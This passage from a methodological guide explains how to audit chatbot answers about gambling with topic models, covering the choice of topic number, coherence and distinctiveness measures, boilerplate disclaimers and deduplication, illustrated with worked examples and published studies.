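Gad and colleagues' own study is a strong warning for audits because changing the model reversed its conclusion. They used topic models to test the regulator's complaint that the risk sections of annual reports were full of boilerplate. Their sample was the risk sections of 1,992 reports that 478 large British companies published for 2018 to 2022.

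The comparison covered 120 LDA models that differed in the number of topics (K, from 25 to 400), the priors, the software and the rules for dropping rare and common words. Fifty models had at least one empty topic and were discarded. The other 70 were ranked on five measures. The best K was 25 by the variety of top words, 35 by coherence and 50 by word intrusion, a test in which GPT-4o had to spot a word that didn't belong among a topic's top words. It was 400 both by how specific the top words were and by coverage of 36 risks drawn from the regulator's guidance. No model ranked in the top five on every measure.

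A further set of six models, for which they had joined common phrases into single units, shows the trade-off:

| K | Coherence | Intruding words found | Listed risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.629 | 64% | 47% |
| 35 | 0.626 | 71% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.602 | 60% | 58% |
| 100 | 0.545 | 45% | 75% |
| 200 | 0.497 | 37% | 89% |
| 400 | 0.473 | 34% | 97% |

Someone checking coverage against a regulator's list would be drawn towards 400 topics, where the topics are hardest to interpret.

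To test for boilerplate, the researchers measured how much of the variation in topics came from changes within a company over time. With 35 topics the figure was 27%, which suggested that companies mostly repeated themselves. With 100 topics it was 75%, which suggested that they adapted their reports to new circumstances.

The number of topics may not account for the whole reversal. The 35-topic model left out words that appeared in fewer than 5% of reports or more than 50%, while the 100-topic model used limits of 1% and 70%, so it kept more words that only some companies use. Random error in the estimated topic shares would also look like change within a company, and may matter more when topics are small. Neither result is enough to establish whether the reports were boilerplate, and a researcher who fitted only one model would have had no reason to doubt its result.

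Other choices also affected the topics. When the researchers joined 533 phrases, 26 of the 35 topics kept a similar label, and when they used stemming, 31 did. They accept that some of these changes may come from random variation. Labels also depended on who wrote them. One researcher called a topic "Scenario analysis", while a team of three called the same topic "Banking".

From these experiments Gad and colleagues drew up a checklist of 20 points for researchers to explain:

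| Stage | Points to explain |
|---|---|
| Preparing the text (9) | How the program divides text into words; stop words; stemming; rare words; frequent words; names, dates and numbers; common phrases; other multiword expressions; any tagging by grammar or meaning |
| Fitting the model (3) | The learning algorithm; α and β; other settings, such as the number of passes |
| Choosing the model (4) | The values of K considered; how many models the researchers fitted and what varied; which scores they used and whether those favour broad or narrow topics; which kind the research question needs |
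| Interpreting the topics (4) | Other methods for refining topics; a chart of the final topics; how the researchers chose labels; where they used expert knowledge |

The checklist doesn't ask for results on several seeds, or whether the main finding holds at another K. An audit should report both.

### A procedure for an audit

1. Write down the question before fitting any model, along with the comparison that would answer it. For example: does chatbot B discuss addiction treatment less than chatbot A?
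2. Find the smallest K that gives the subject of the question its own topic. Use the scores only to rule out plainly poor models.
3. Add two or three larger values, such as 25 and 40 if the smallest is 15, and fit each on at least ten seeds.
4. Repeat the comparison in every model. If a larger K splits the subject, add the shares of its parts.
5. Report the results for every K, and keep a finding only if its direction and rough size hold throughout.

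Suppose treatment takes up 6% of chatbot A's text and 2% of chatbot B's at K = 15. At K = 25 it splits into helplines and counselling, which together take up 5.5% of A's text and 2.2% of B's, so treatment still has a larger share of A's text. A claim that bonuses are B's largest topic might not hold at a larger K, because bonuses could split into welcome offers and wagering requirements, and each could be smaller than another topic.

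*From Gentlemen to Frontiermen* follows much of this procedure. Its preferred model has 12 topics, but it reports that the same types of masculinity rise and decline at every K from 7 to 12. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that one of those types, the country squire, does not appear with 10 or fewer topics.

Agreement across values of K can't correct a fault that all the models share, such as a badly chosen question list or a missing stop word. The procedure can also discard a real finding. If the 60 recommendations to use an unlicensed site form a topic at K = 60 but at no smaller value, that topic fails the fifth step, even though users would still have received the recommendations. The auditor should report them separately from the topic model's results.

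## Coherence: whether the words of a topic belong together

A coherence score measures how often a topic's top words appear near one another in some body of text. "Deposit", "limit" and "budget" should score well in most writing about money, and "deposit", "horse" and "password" should score badly. Researchers use coherence to choose K, to compare LDA with BERTopic, and to reassure readers that the topics make sense. A program can calculate the score in minutes without anyone reading a response.

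### Three common measures

The three measures auditors are most likely to meet all start from each topic's top words, usually 5 to 20. They differ in the text they use for counting and how they turn the counts into a score.

Mimno, Wallach and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models*, introduced the measure now known as UMass, after the University of Massachusetts. For a word a and a word b that ranks above it in the topic, the score is

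UMass(a, b) = ln[(D(a, b) + 1) / D(b)],

where D(b) is the number of documents that contain b and D(a, b) is the number that contain both. A score near 0 means that a appears in nearly every document that contains b, and a more negative score means that it appears in fewer of them. UMass needs only the ordered list of top words and the corpus that the auditor has already modelled.

Normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

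NPMI(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] / −ln P(a, b).

Here P(a) is the share of windows that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. A window is a stretch of text, often ten words long, and each window starts one word after the previous one. NPMI is 1 for words that always appear together, 0 for unrelated words, and −1 for words that never appear together. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words. The auditor must choose the window length and the reference corpus, which is the text where the program counts the words. The reference corpus can be the modelled corpus or an outside one such as Wikipedia.

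C_V comes from Röder, Both and Hinneburg (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Topic Coherence Measures*. It uses windows of 110 words. For each of the N top words, the program lists that word's NPMI with every top word, including itself. Calling these lists v₁ to v_N, the score is

C_V = average over i of cos(vᵢ, v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N).

The cosine is 1 when a word's list is proportional to the total, so C_V is high when the top words all tend to appear with the same words. Röder and colleagues justify this indirect comparison with the example of two competing car brands. Texts seldom mention both brands, so their direct score is low, but both appear with "road" and "speed", so their lists are similar.

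### A worked example with boilerplate

Suppose the helpline advice that ends 2,700 of the 3,000 gambling responses includes the words "fun" and "helpline", and that neither appears in the other 300. Suppose also that "licence" appears in 30% of responses, "regulator" in 20%, and both in 12%. If each whole response counts as one window, the two scores are

fun, helpline: ln[0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9)] / −ln 0.9 = 0.105 / 0.105 = 1

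licence, regulator: ln[0.12 / (0.3 × 0.2)] / −ln 0.12 = 0.693 / 2.120 ≈ 0.33.

The closing advice gets the highest possible score. The pair about licensing gets a third of that, even though it could help a regulator see how the chatbots treat different questions.

The table adds a pair of words that each appear in 90% of responses but are unrelated, as "important" and "consider" might be. It also gives the UMass score, calculated with "licence" ranked above "regulator", and PMI, which is the numerator of the NPMI formula.

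| Pair | Share with each word | Share with both | UMass | PMI | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fun, helpline | 90%, 90% | 90% | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| licence, regulator | 30%, 20% | 12% | −0.91 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| important, consider | 90%, 90% | 81% | −0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

UMass ranks even the unconnected pair above "licence" and "regulator", because common words often share a document. Mimno and colleagues had a similar result with research abstracts. A general topic about training programmes ("students, program, summer") was among their best-scoring, at −167, while a good topic about neurons scored −252.

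PMI ranks the licensing pair first. NPMI reverses that order because it divides PMI by −ln P(a, b), which is very small for a pair that appears almost everywhere. Using PMI instead isn't a simple fix, though, because Röder and colleagues found that NPMI agreed better on average with people's ratings of topics.

Repeated text can therefore look coherent. Schofield, Thompson and Mimno, in *Quantifying the Effects of Text Duplication on Semantic Models*, write that verbatim repetition looks "more topical than actual topics" to an algorithm. They added copies of one article to a collection of 2,500 news texts. LDA's fit to the other articles hardly changed until the copies outnumbered those articles, probably because one topic could absorb the copies. They also warn that coherence may improve when a topic reproduces one document, because most documents make sense internally.

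In an audit, this can make careful cleaning look like a mistake. Suppose 14 topics have an average NPMI of 0.20 and a fifteenth, which consists of the helpline advice, scores 1, so the overall average is 0.25. If the auditor removes the advice and the other topics stay the same, the average falls to 0.20, and anyone choosing between the two versions by coherence would keep the advice in.

### Using an outside reference corpus

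An auditor can avoid much of this by counting words in text that the chatbots didn't write. Suppose that in an encyclopedia "fun" appears in 2% of windows, "helpline" in 0.1%, and both in 0.003%. Their NPMI drops from 1 to 0.04. Suppose also that "licence" appears in 1% of windows, "regulator" in 0.5%, and both in 0.05%. That pair scores 0.30, nearly the same as before. The informative pair now ranks first, because writers in general connect licences with regulators much more than fun with helplines.

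This doesn't catch all boilerplate. "Helpline", "confidential" and "support" often appear together in ordinary English, so a topic made of those words would score well against any reference corpus. The auditor still has to count the repeated passages directly.

Specialist terms are hard to score against a general corpus. Gamblers use "rollover" for the number of times they must bet a bonus before withdrawing it, but a general encyclopedia is more likely to use the word for car accidents, so a sensible topic with "rollover", "bonus" and "withdraw" could score badly. GamStop, Britain's self-exclusion scheme, may appear too rarely in a general corpus for a reliable count. A phrase that the auditor has joined into one term, such as "self_exclusion", won't appear there unless the auditor prepares the reference text in the same way.

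Röder and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice. They compared coherence scores with people's ratings of topics, counting words first in the modelled corpus and then in Wikipedia. For topics from internet newsgroups, using Wikipedia raised NPMI's correlation with the ratings from 0.49 to 0.78. For topics from genomics articles, it lowered NPMI's correlation from 0.63 to 0.59 and PMI's from 0.62 to 0.48. C_V's correlation rose with Wikipedia on both sets.

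For a gambling audit, a collection of regulators' guidance, news reports and advice pages would probably be a better reference corpus than an encyclopedia. It would use the specialist vocabulary in its proper sense and wouldn't contain the chatbots' own closing passages. The auditor could also calculate coherence on both the responses and the outside corpus. A topic that scores very highly on the responses but poorly on the outside corpus is likely to be boilerplate or jargon, and reading a few responses will show which.

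### Why a score of 0.5 has no general meaning

Changing the window can alter a score as much as changing the corpus. Suppose each gambling response has 150 words, which gives a ten-word window 141 positions, and that "licence" and "regulator" appear at most once per response. If the two words are side by side in the 360 responses that contain both, their NPMI is about 0.66, twice the score for whole responses. If they are always ten or more words apart, no window contains both and the score is −1. That score also depends on how the software avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Röder and colleagues add a constant of 10⁻¹², which changes the −1 to about −0.71. A short window doesn't solve the boilerplate problem either, since "fun" and "helpline" would score about 0.93 if they were side by side.

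The measures also have different scales. A score of 0.5 is practically impossible on UMass, where the best score for common words is about 0. The same score indicates a strong association on NPMI but can indicate quite a weak one on C_V, as the next table shows for topics in which every pair of top words has the same NPMI.

| NPMI of every pair | C_V with 5 top words | C_V with 10 top words |
|---|---|---|
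| 0 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ten unrelated words have a C_V score of 1/√10, or 0.32, rather than zero, because each word's list includes its NPMI with itself, which is always 1. This fits the examples that Röder and colleagues give from a 200-topic model of Wikipedia. The five worst topics scored between 0.27 and 0.35, and the lowest began "mark paul heart take read". The best, about buying and selling companies, scored 0.94. With ten words, C_V passes 0.5 when the average NPMI between pairs is only about 0.07.

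Published coherence scores often lack the details needed to compare them. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers that proposed topic models based on neural networks. Of those that reported coherence, only 28% clearly named the reference corpus, and 61% specified the implementation. Six cited the same earlier study and its code, but the study recommends a large corpus from the same source as the modelled text, while the code defaults to Wikipedia. Several papers used whole documents as windows for NPMI, a version that Hoyle and colleagues say nobody had checked against human judgement. The worked example above also uses that version, because it makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

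The scores alone don't show whether BERTopic's 0.09 on childcare workers' answers is worse than LDA's 0.48 on Reddit posts about women's health. Within one audit, comparisons are safer if the auditor keeps the measure, number of top words, window, reference corpus, text preparation and software version the same, and reports them all. Printing each topic's score beside its words also helps, since an average can hide one boilerplate topic with a perfect score and several topics with poor ones.

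### How well coherence matches human judgement

Until about 2009, researchers mostly evaluated topic models by held-out likelihood. They adopted coherence after finding that held-out likelihood could favour topics that people found harder to interpret. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They fitted three kinds of model to 8,447 newspaper articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 and 150 topics. In a word intrusion test, eight people per task then tried to spot a word that the researchers had inserted among a topic's top five words.

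The correlated topic model, a relative of LDA that lets topics vary together, usually predicted the held-out text best, but people found its topics the hardest to understand. One LDA topic consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the inserted word, although it was part of the topic the model had produced.

Mimno and colleagues then showed that counting the documents in which a topic's words appear together, as the UMass score does, could identify many bad topics. Two experts from an American neurological institute rated 148 topics from a model of 300,000 grant and journal abstracts. They called 90 good, 21 intermediate and 37 bad. UMass scores a randomly chosen good topic above a randomly chosen intermediate or bad one 87% of the time. The number of words assigned to each topic, a much cruder measure, ranks the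 good one higher 79% of the time. Of the 20 topics with the lowest coherence, 15 were bad, so a low score is a fair reason to read a topic closely.

The experts called many of the faulty topics "chained". One contained both "fatty" and "nucleic" because each goes with "acids", although they belong to different subjects. Such topics usually had low coherence, because few documents contained words from both subjects. But coherence did not flag a topic that combined "cortex" with "fmri", a type of brain scan, because the two often appear in the same abstracts, even though the experts considered them distinct concepts. In a gambling audit, "deposit" could similarly join a topic about spending limits to one about payment methods. If most responses mention both subjects, coherence would not reveal the mixture.

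Röder and colleagues carried out the largest search for a better score, testing 237,912 combinations of measures and settings against human ratings of topics from six collections. With Wikipedia as the reference, the average correlation with the ratings across the six collections was 0.73 for C_V, 0.65 for NPMI, 0.60 for PMI and 0.36 for UMass. C_V's figure is probably somewhat inflated, because C_V was selected from so many combinations using the same ratings. But when they left out each collection in turn, C_V or a close variant still came first.

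Hoyle and colleagues found much weaker agreement six years later. They fitted LDA and two neural models to newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50 topics each, and had at least 15 people judge every topic. One of the neural models, D-VAE, clearly had the highest NPMI. People were better at spotting inserted words in D-VAE's topics, but they rated LDA's topics as more closely related. With the two collections combined, the best correlations with people's ratings were 0.44 for NPMI and 0.42 for C_V. These are rank correlations, unlike those of Röder and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. Hoyle and colleagues also selected models with high NPMI, which may have lowered the correlations by reducing the variation among topics.

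Hoyle and colleagues also tested coherence as a way to choose between models. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two competing models. Depending on the measure, the reference corpus and the task, 19% to 48% of the statistically significant differences in coherence were not matched by a meaningful difference in the human judgements.

Among the topics where NPMI and people's judgments disagreed most, the highest NPMI, 0.56, belonged to a string of abbreviations from newspaper summaries of company earnings ("inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr"), which people rated 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 3. Words from death notices ("condolences mourns mourn") scored 0.38, but only 23% of people spotted the inserted word, when guessing would give about 17%. By contrast, "medicaid medicare hospitals welfare uninsured patients" scored 0.13, and 96% spotted the inserted word.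 These disagreements are relevant to studying chatbots because earnings summaries and death notices repeat the same formulas, much as chatbot disclaimers do.

Human judgements are also limited by whether the judges know the words. Crowdworkers knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA, but only 70% for D-VAE, which tended to produce narrow, technical topics. D-VAE's results improved when the researchers dropped answers from people who didn't know the words. A person who has never placed a bet may miss the connection between "rollover" and "withdraw" that a gambling regulator would see at once. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that judges should know the field.

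### Language models as raters

Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, gave the same 300 topics to that year's ChatGPT, with much the same instructions as the crowdworkers had received. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the topics matched the human ranking. For NPMI and C_V, it uses the best settings that Hoyle and colleagues had found. The last row shows how well people agreed with one another.

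| Method | Rating how related the words are | Spotting the inserted word |
|---|---|---|
| NPMI | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| C_V | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| ChatGPT | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| Agreement among people | 0.65 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT's ratings came close to the human ceiling. On the other task, it found 72.2% of the inserted words and people found 71.2%, but ChatGPT and people did well on different topics, so its results correlated with theirs no better than the older scores did. FLAN-T5, a smaller open model, reached only 0.25 on ratings. Current models may well do better than either.

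Even with a better rater, we can't tell from a topic's word list whether its responses belong together. Stammbach and colleagues tested this by fitting LDA with 20 different numbers of topics to texts that people had already sorted into categories. They correlated ChatGPT's ratings of the top words with how well the topics matched those categories, and got 0.61 for summaries of American bills, and −0.38 and 0.03 for Wikipedia articles with broad and specific categories. They then had ChatGPT label ten documents from each of several topics and measured how often the labels within a topic agreed. The correlations for this measure were 0.59, 0.72 and 0.72. The Wikipedia results are the fairer test because they had used the bills to develop their prompts, and on Wikipedia the agreement between document labels tracked the categories much better than the word ratings did.

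The newer *LLM Reading Tea Leaves*, by Yang, Zhao and colleagues, proposes WALM (Word Agreement with Language Model), which scores the topics and the model's representation of each document jointly, because most existing scores cover only one of them. Many applied studies still rely mainly on the top words. Cheese, Bichoo and colleagues (2025), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Explore Patient Perspectives on AI Avatars*, compared topic models on 167 sentences of feedback about a hospital video. Coherence ranged from 0.4844 for LDA to 0.5630 for a version of BERTopic, though 167 sentences are far too few to support four decimal places. The team chose the BERTopic version after also reading the topics. One of its four topics consisted of short replies with little or no content.

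### Coherent topics with weakly assigned documents

The quality of a topic's words can differ widely from the quality of its document assignments, as a study of veterinary records shows. Noble, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive representation of health-related phenotypes in one million dogs using topic modelling*, ran BERTopic on the notes from one million consultations in Britain, each about a different dog. Without a limit, BERTopic produced more than 900 topics, many of them meaningless or nearly identical, so the researchers capped the number at 200.

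The average C_V was 0.85 across the 197 topics they scored. They counted 184 topics as good (0.7 or more) and two as poor (less than 0.5). Yet only 6.9% of the records belonged to their assigned topic with a probability above 0.5, and the median probability was 0.049. In the gambling corpus, 6.9% would be 207 of the 3,000 responses.

Noble and colleagues explain that illnesses overlap, so a record's embedding may lie between several clusters. This is plausible because a single consultation can cover a cough, a booster injection and a torn nail. A low probability doesn't make an assignment wrong. An even spread over 200 topics would give each a probability of 0.005, and the median record's probability for its assigned topic was about ten times that. But the analysis counted each record only under its most probable topic, so a record with a probability of 0.05 for coughing and 0.04 for vaccination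 would count only as coughing.

They also argue that the high coherence confirms that the topics are clinically meaningful and distinct, which is more than C_V can show. C_V uses only each topic's top words, so shuffling the records among the topics afterwards would not change it. It also scores each topic separately, so it doesn't measure overlap between topics, and 53 of the 200 topics contained words about vaccination or boosters. Ten topics scored exactly 1.0, which the formula gives only when the top words never appear without one another. That pattern is more typical of standard text pasted into records than of a vet's own description of an illness.

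Better evidence for the topics comes from facts that the model didn't use. A spaying topic was about a hundred times less likely in male dogs than in females, topics about ticks and fear of fireworks rose at the same seasons each year, and diabetes was more common in breeds already known to be prone to it. Such patterns can still show up when many topic assignments are doubtful, because errors that affect all groups equally tend to weaken differences between groups rather than create them.

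An audit can't assume that errors are equal across chatbots, because a chatbot that writes long, wide-ranging answers will probably have more responses that fall between clusters. An auditor should report the distribution of assignment probabilities for each chatbot, and check whether differences in prevalence remain when responses with weak assignments are left out or divided among their most likely topics. Both checks can be done without a coherence score, and they are still needed when C_V is 0.85.

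## Distinctiveness: whether topics differ from one another

Measures of distinctiveness compare topics with one another. Most coherence scores rate each topic separately, so a topic model that returned the same coherent topic ten times would score well. In an audit, repeated topics can hide a finding. If addiction takes up 9% of a chatbot's text but the topic model splits it among three nearly identical topics, each gets about 3% and none looks important.

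### Ways to measure difference

The simplest measure is topic diversity, the number of different words among all the topics' top words divided by the total number of top words. Ten topics with ten top words each have 100 top words in total. If those include 62 different words, diversity is 62/100 = 0.62. It would be 1 if no word appeared twice, and 0.1 if all ten lists were the same.

Two very different models can both score 0.62. In one, "gambling", "site", "risk" and "help" might appear in all ten topics' word lists, which otherwise hardly overlap. In the other, two pairs of topics might share all ten words and two more pairs might share nine, so that the ten topics cover only six subjects. The table compares these models by the Jaccard overlap between their topics' word lists.

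| | Four words in every topic | Four near-identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Topic diversity | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average overlap across all 45 pairs of topics | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Highest overlap of any pair | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Average overlap makes the model with duplicated topics look better than the one whose topics all share four words, and the duplicates show up only in the highest overlap. An auditor should therefore list the overlap for every pair of topics and read the pairs that overlap most. Near-identical topics probably need merging, while four words that appear in every topic may just need removing from the word lists.

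Exclusivity measures how far a word belongs to one topic. It is the word's probability in that topic divided by the sum of its probabilities in all topics. If "licence" has a probability of 1% in the licensing topic, 0.025% in the bonus topic and almost none elsewhere, its exclusivity in the licensing topic is 0.01/0.01025, or about 0.98. Rare words easily score high, because a misspelling that occurs once belongs entirely to one topic. FREX, short for frequency and exclusivity, corrects for this. It gives each word a percentile within the topic for exclusivity (E) and for frequency (F), both between 0 and 1, and combines them as

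FREX = 1 / (w/E + (1 − w)/F),

where w is the weight on exclusivity. With w = 0.5, "licence" might have E = 0.95 and F = 0.90, which gives 0.92. "Site" is common everywhere, so with E = 0.20 and F = 0.99 it gets 0.33. The misspelling, with E = 0.99 and F = 0.10, gets 0.18. A word needs both properties to score well.

Top-word lists ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses all of it, by comparing two topics' distributions, p and q, with their average, m:

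JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m).

The divergence is 0 for identical topics and 1 for topics with no words in common. Suppose two topics each give 40% of their probability to the same ten disclaimer words, in the same proportions, and share nothing else. Their divergence is 0.6, so they differ a good deal. But if those ten words are the most probable in each topic, the printed lists of each topic's top ten words will be identical.

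The silhouette score, introduced earlier as a way to choose K, also measures how distinct clusters of embeddings are. Topics can score high on diversity but very low on silhouette. *Mapping the Intellectual Landscape of Giftedness in Early Childhood* (Karakaş Mısır, 2026) used BERTopic to sort 518 abstracts into five topics, with a diversity of 0.82 but a silhouette score of only 0.0468. Roughly speaking, a typical abstract was about 5% closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. BERTopic favours top words that are rare in other clusters, so it can produce distinct word lists even when the documents overlap heavily.

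Karakaş Mısır preferred BERTopic partly because LDA and STM had slightly negative silhouette scores. That comparison favours BERTopic because it is the only one of the three methods that uses embeddings.

### Coherence plotted against exclusivity

Common words can raise a topic's coherence score, but many topics are likely to share them. STM users therefore often plot coherence on the horizontal axis and exclusivity on the vertical axis. Each point is one topic or one model's average, and users look for points near the upper right. As K grows, exclusivity usually rises and coherence falls, so choosing K is often a compromise between the two.

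Baxter, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Public Versus Academic Discourse on ChatGPT in Health Care*, used this plot to choose among models with 5 to 10 topics for 1,806 posts on X. They chose eight topics, and about 87% of the 160 top words they list are unique. One topic's list begins "will, use, just, think, great". None of its 20 words appears in another list, so the topic is as distinct as possible by that measure, but the words give little idea of its subject. The researchers labelled it "ChatGPT as text generator" after reading the posts.

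Boilerplate can score even higher on this plot. In the gambling corpus, a topic made up of helpline advice would have an almost perfect UMass coherence score. If its words rarely occurred elsewhere, its exclusivity would also be close to 1, which would put it in the upper right corner, where an auditor expects to find the best topics.

Reducing overlap can also lower coherence. Janssens, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data*, had a language model pick the two most similar topics, merged them, and repeated this until they reached a chosen number. This gave more diverse topics than raising the minimum cluster size did on three collections of tweets. But on tweets about cyberbullying, coherence was lower than with the simpler method, at both 30 and 15 topics. One of the four language models, Llama-3, often failed to answer when the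 material was racist or sexually violent. An auditor studying self-harm or drug misuse could run into the same problem.

### What a plot of clusters can't show

Many papers support a claim that their topics are distinct with a plot that shows each document as a coloured dot. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-powered topic modeling*, used such plots to compare LDA and BERTopic on 1,837 abstracts about opioids and cardiovascular risks in women. LDA had 18 topics and BERTopic had 21, although the paper's abstract gives 23. The researchers used t-SNE, a method of compressing data for plotting, to reduce each abstract's topic probabilities to three dimensions. BERTopic's groups looked more compact and further apart, which the researchers took as a sign of better coherence and clearer differences between topics.

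The t-SNE plot is weak evidence of how much the topics differ. t-SNE is designed to keep close neighbours together, but it doesn't preserve the distances between groups, so a wide gap need not mean a large difference. Showing the topics in only two or three dimensions also causes some distortion. At most three points can all be equally far apart on a flat page, and at most four in three dimensions, so 21 equally distinct topics can't look equally distinct in either.

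A more serious problem is that the plot used topic probabilities rather than the texts. If a program assigned each abstract to one of 21 topics at random and gave that topic a probability of 1, the plot would still show 21 tight, well-separated groups. The plot therefore mainly shows how firmly a model assigns documents to topics, and clustering programs often assign them more firmly than LDA does.

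The study's other results give little reason to think that BERTopic's topics were more distinct. Two BERTopic topics have the same label, "Opioid Use and Associated Health Aspects in Various Patient Populations", and 13 of the 21 labels contain "opioid" or "opioids". Experts read the abstracts in one randomly chosen topic from each model and judged 44 of LDA's 49 relevant (90%) and 45 of BERTopic's 53 (85%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. BERTopic had better UMass scores, between −1.1 and 0 compared with −3.1 to −1 for LDA. But UMass scores tend to be higher for common words, and every abstract came from a search for the same three terms, so the shared vocabulary may have raised BERTopic's scores.

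An auditor can still use a plot to find odd groups of responses to read. A better way to test separation is to calculate distances from the original embeddings and read responses near the border between two topics.

### Why answers about one regulated domain overlap

Some overlap between topics comes from the domain itself. Nearly every answer about gambling uses words like "site", "bet" and "deposit". Most answers also carry a disclaimer, and chatbots tend to structure their answers similarly, with headings such as "Key points" and a closing tip. If a 150-word response had 30 words of helpline advice, 30 of general gambling vocabulary and 15 of standard headings and connecting phrases, half of it would be much the same whatever the question.

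Chatbots also cover several subjects in one answer. If nearly every answer about choosing a site discusses licences, bonuses and payment methods together, LDA can't easily separate them using word counts. It may return three topics that each mix all three subjects in slightly different proportions.

Some overlap between topics is appropriate. "Deposit" belongs in both a topic about spending limits and one about payment methods, and removing it from either to make them more distinct would misrepresent the answers. An auditor therefore needs to know which words two topics share as well as how many.

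### Topics that follow the chatbot or the language

Topics can be distinct without differing by subject. They may instead correspond to the questions on the list, as explained earlier, or to the chatbots that wrote the answers.

Chatbots' prose differs enough that a topic model could separate responses by chatbot rather than by subject. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 and trained a classifier to name the model behind each response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, accuracy was still 88.9%. LDA also ignores word order, so its input contains enough information to tell chatbots apart. With only the layout left, such as headings, bold text and lists, accuracy was 73.1%. After another model paraphrased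 every response, accuracy was still 91.4%, so rewriting a corpus in one neutral style probably wouldn't solve the problem.

Newer models are still easy to tell apart under favourable conditions. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify who had written stories, news articles and opinion pieces, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 35.1% of texts from eight other developers. In their explanations, the models described GPT as hedging its claims and pointing out gaps in the evidence, and Gemini as using many adjectives and stock phrases. In a regulated domain, hedging is also part of the advice, so an auditor can't always treat style as noise.

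These differences are smaller when models have less freedom. When one of four models had polished an existing research abstract, *Beyond Via* (2026) could identify the model only about 60% of the time. The differences also change over time. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to five model families, and several classifiers identified the family with over 99% accuracy. On new kinds of text from newer versions of the models, the best classifier's accuracy was 74.27%. A list of phrases that one chatbot often uses, compiled to clean this year's corpus, may therefore be out of date by the next audit.

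A classifier is trained to separate the sources, while a topic model picks up strong patterns of any kind, so these figures can't predict how many topics will reflect which chatbot wrote the text. Thompson and Mimno (2018), in *Authorless Topic Models*, measured this more directly in two collections of texts. Between 30% and 50% of topics were closely tied to information about the texts, such as their author, whatever the size of the model. They suggest checking whether many authors contribute to each topic and whether those authors use similar words in it.

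For the gambling audit, this means counting each topic's responses by chatbot and by question. Suppose 285 of a topic's 300 responses come from chatbot B. If those 285 cover 38 of the 40 questions and the topic's top words are "overall", "ensure" and "crucial", the topic almost certainly reflects B's style. If they cover only four questions about choosing a site and the top words are brand names, the topic may be an important finding about what B recommends.

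The language of a text can dominate its embedding in the same way. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, embedded German and French summaries of the same Swiss court cases with a multilingual model. The two languages separated almost exactly along the direction in which the embeddings varied most. An auditor who clustered English and Polish answers about gambling could get two sets of topics covering the same subjects, one set for each language.

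### Removing repeated text

Repeated passages may do little harm if the model confines them to their own topic. Schofield and colleagues tested this by adding 100 words of "lorem ipsum", a dummy Latin text, to some of the articles in a news collection. Even when a tenth of the articles contained it, the text took up an average of one topic in models with up to 40 topics, and three in a model with 320. The model had more trouble isolating the added passage when it was ordinary news text. Helpline advice is even harder to isolate because it appears in 90% of the gambling responses and shares words with real topics about addiction.

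Schofield and colleagues recommend first fitting a model with slightly more topics than needed. If the repeated text stays in one or two topics, the researcher can ignore those topics and leave the corpus unchanged. Otherwise, the researcher has to remove the repeated text before fitting the model again.

In an audit, a disclaimer removed as noise may be what the regulator cares about. Before removing one, the auditor should therefore count it and record its wording and position in each response. The 300 gambling responses without the helpline advice may matter most, but a topic model is unlikely to group them because it works from the words that responses contain.

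Removing only some of the disclaimers can make chatbots look more different than they are. If a search pattern catches chatbot A's fixed disclaimer but misses B's, which varies in wording, B's disclaimers stay in the corpus and may form a topic that makes it look as if only B gives warnings.

Deleting near-duplicate responses is riskier because it can distort how often a topic appears. When Schofield and colleagues prepared their news collections, they kept only the longest of any articles that shared more than 70% of their words. Suppose chatbot A answers 40 questions 25 times each. For ten questions, it recommends treatment in nearly the same words every time. Its answers to the other 30 vary and never mention treatment. Treatment appears in 250 of its 1,000 responses, or 25%. After deletion, it appears in 10 of 760, or 1.3%. A safer method is to fit the model on the reduced corpus and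 use it to assign topics to all 3,000 responses.

They also deleted any run of seven words that appeared in more than ten documents. This works well for removing disclaimers, but if all 60 documents recommending an unlicensed site include "you can sign up there in minutes", it deletes that sentence too. An auditor should read the list of deleted phrases before fitting a topic model.

### Separating subjects and sources

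Splitting responses into sentences helps when topics overlap because one answer covers several subjects. It doesn't remove a chatbot's style, however, and short headings such as "Final tip" can form their own clusters.

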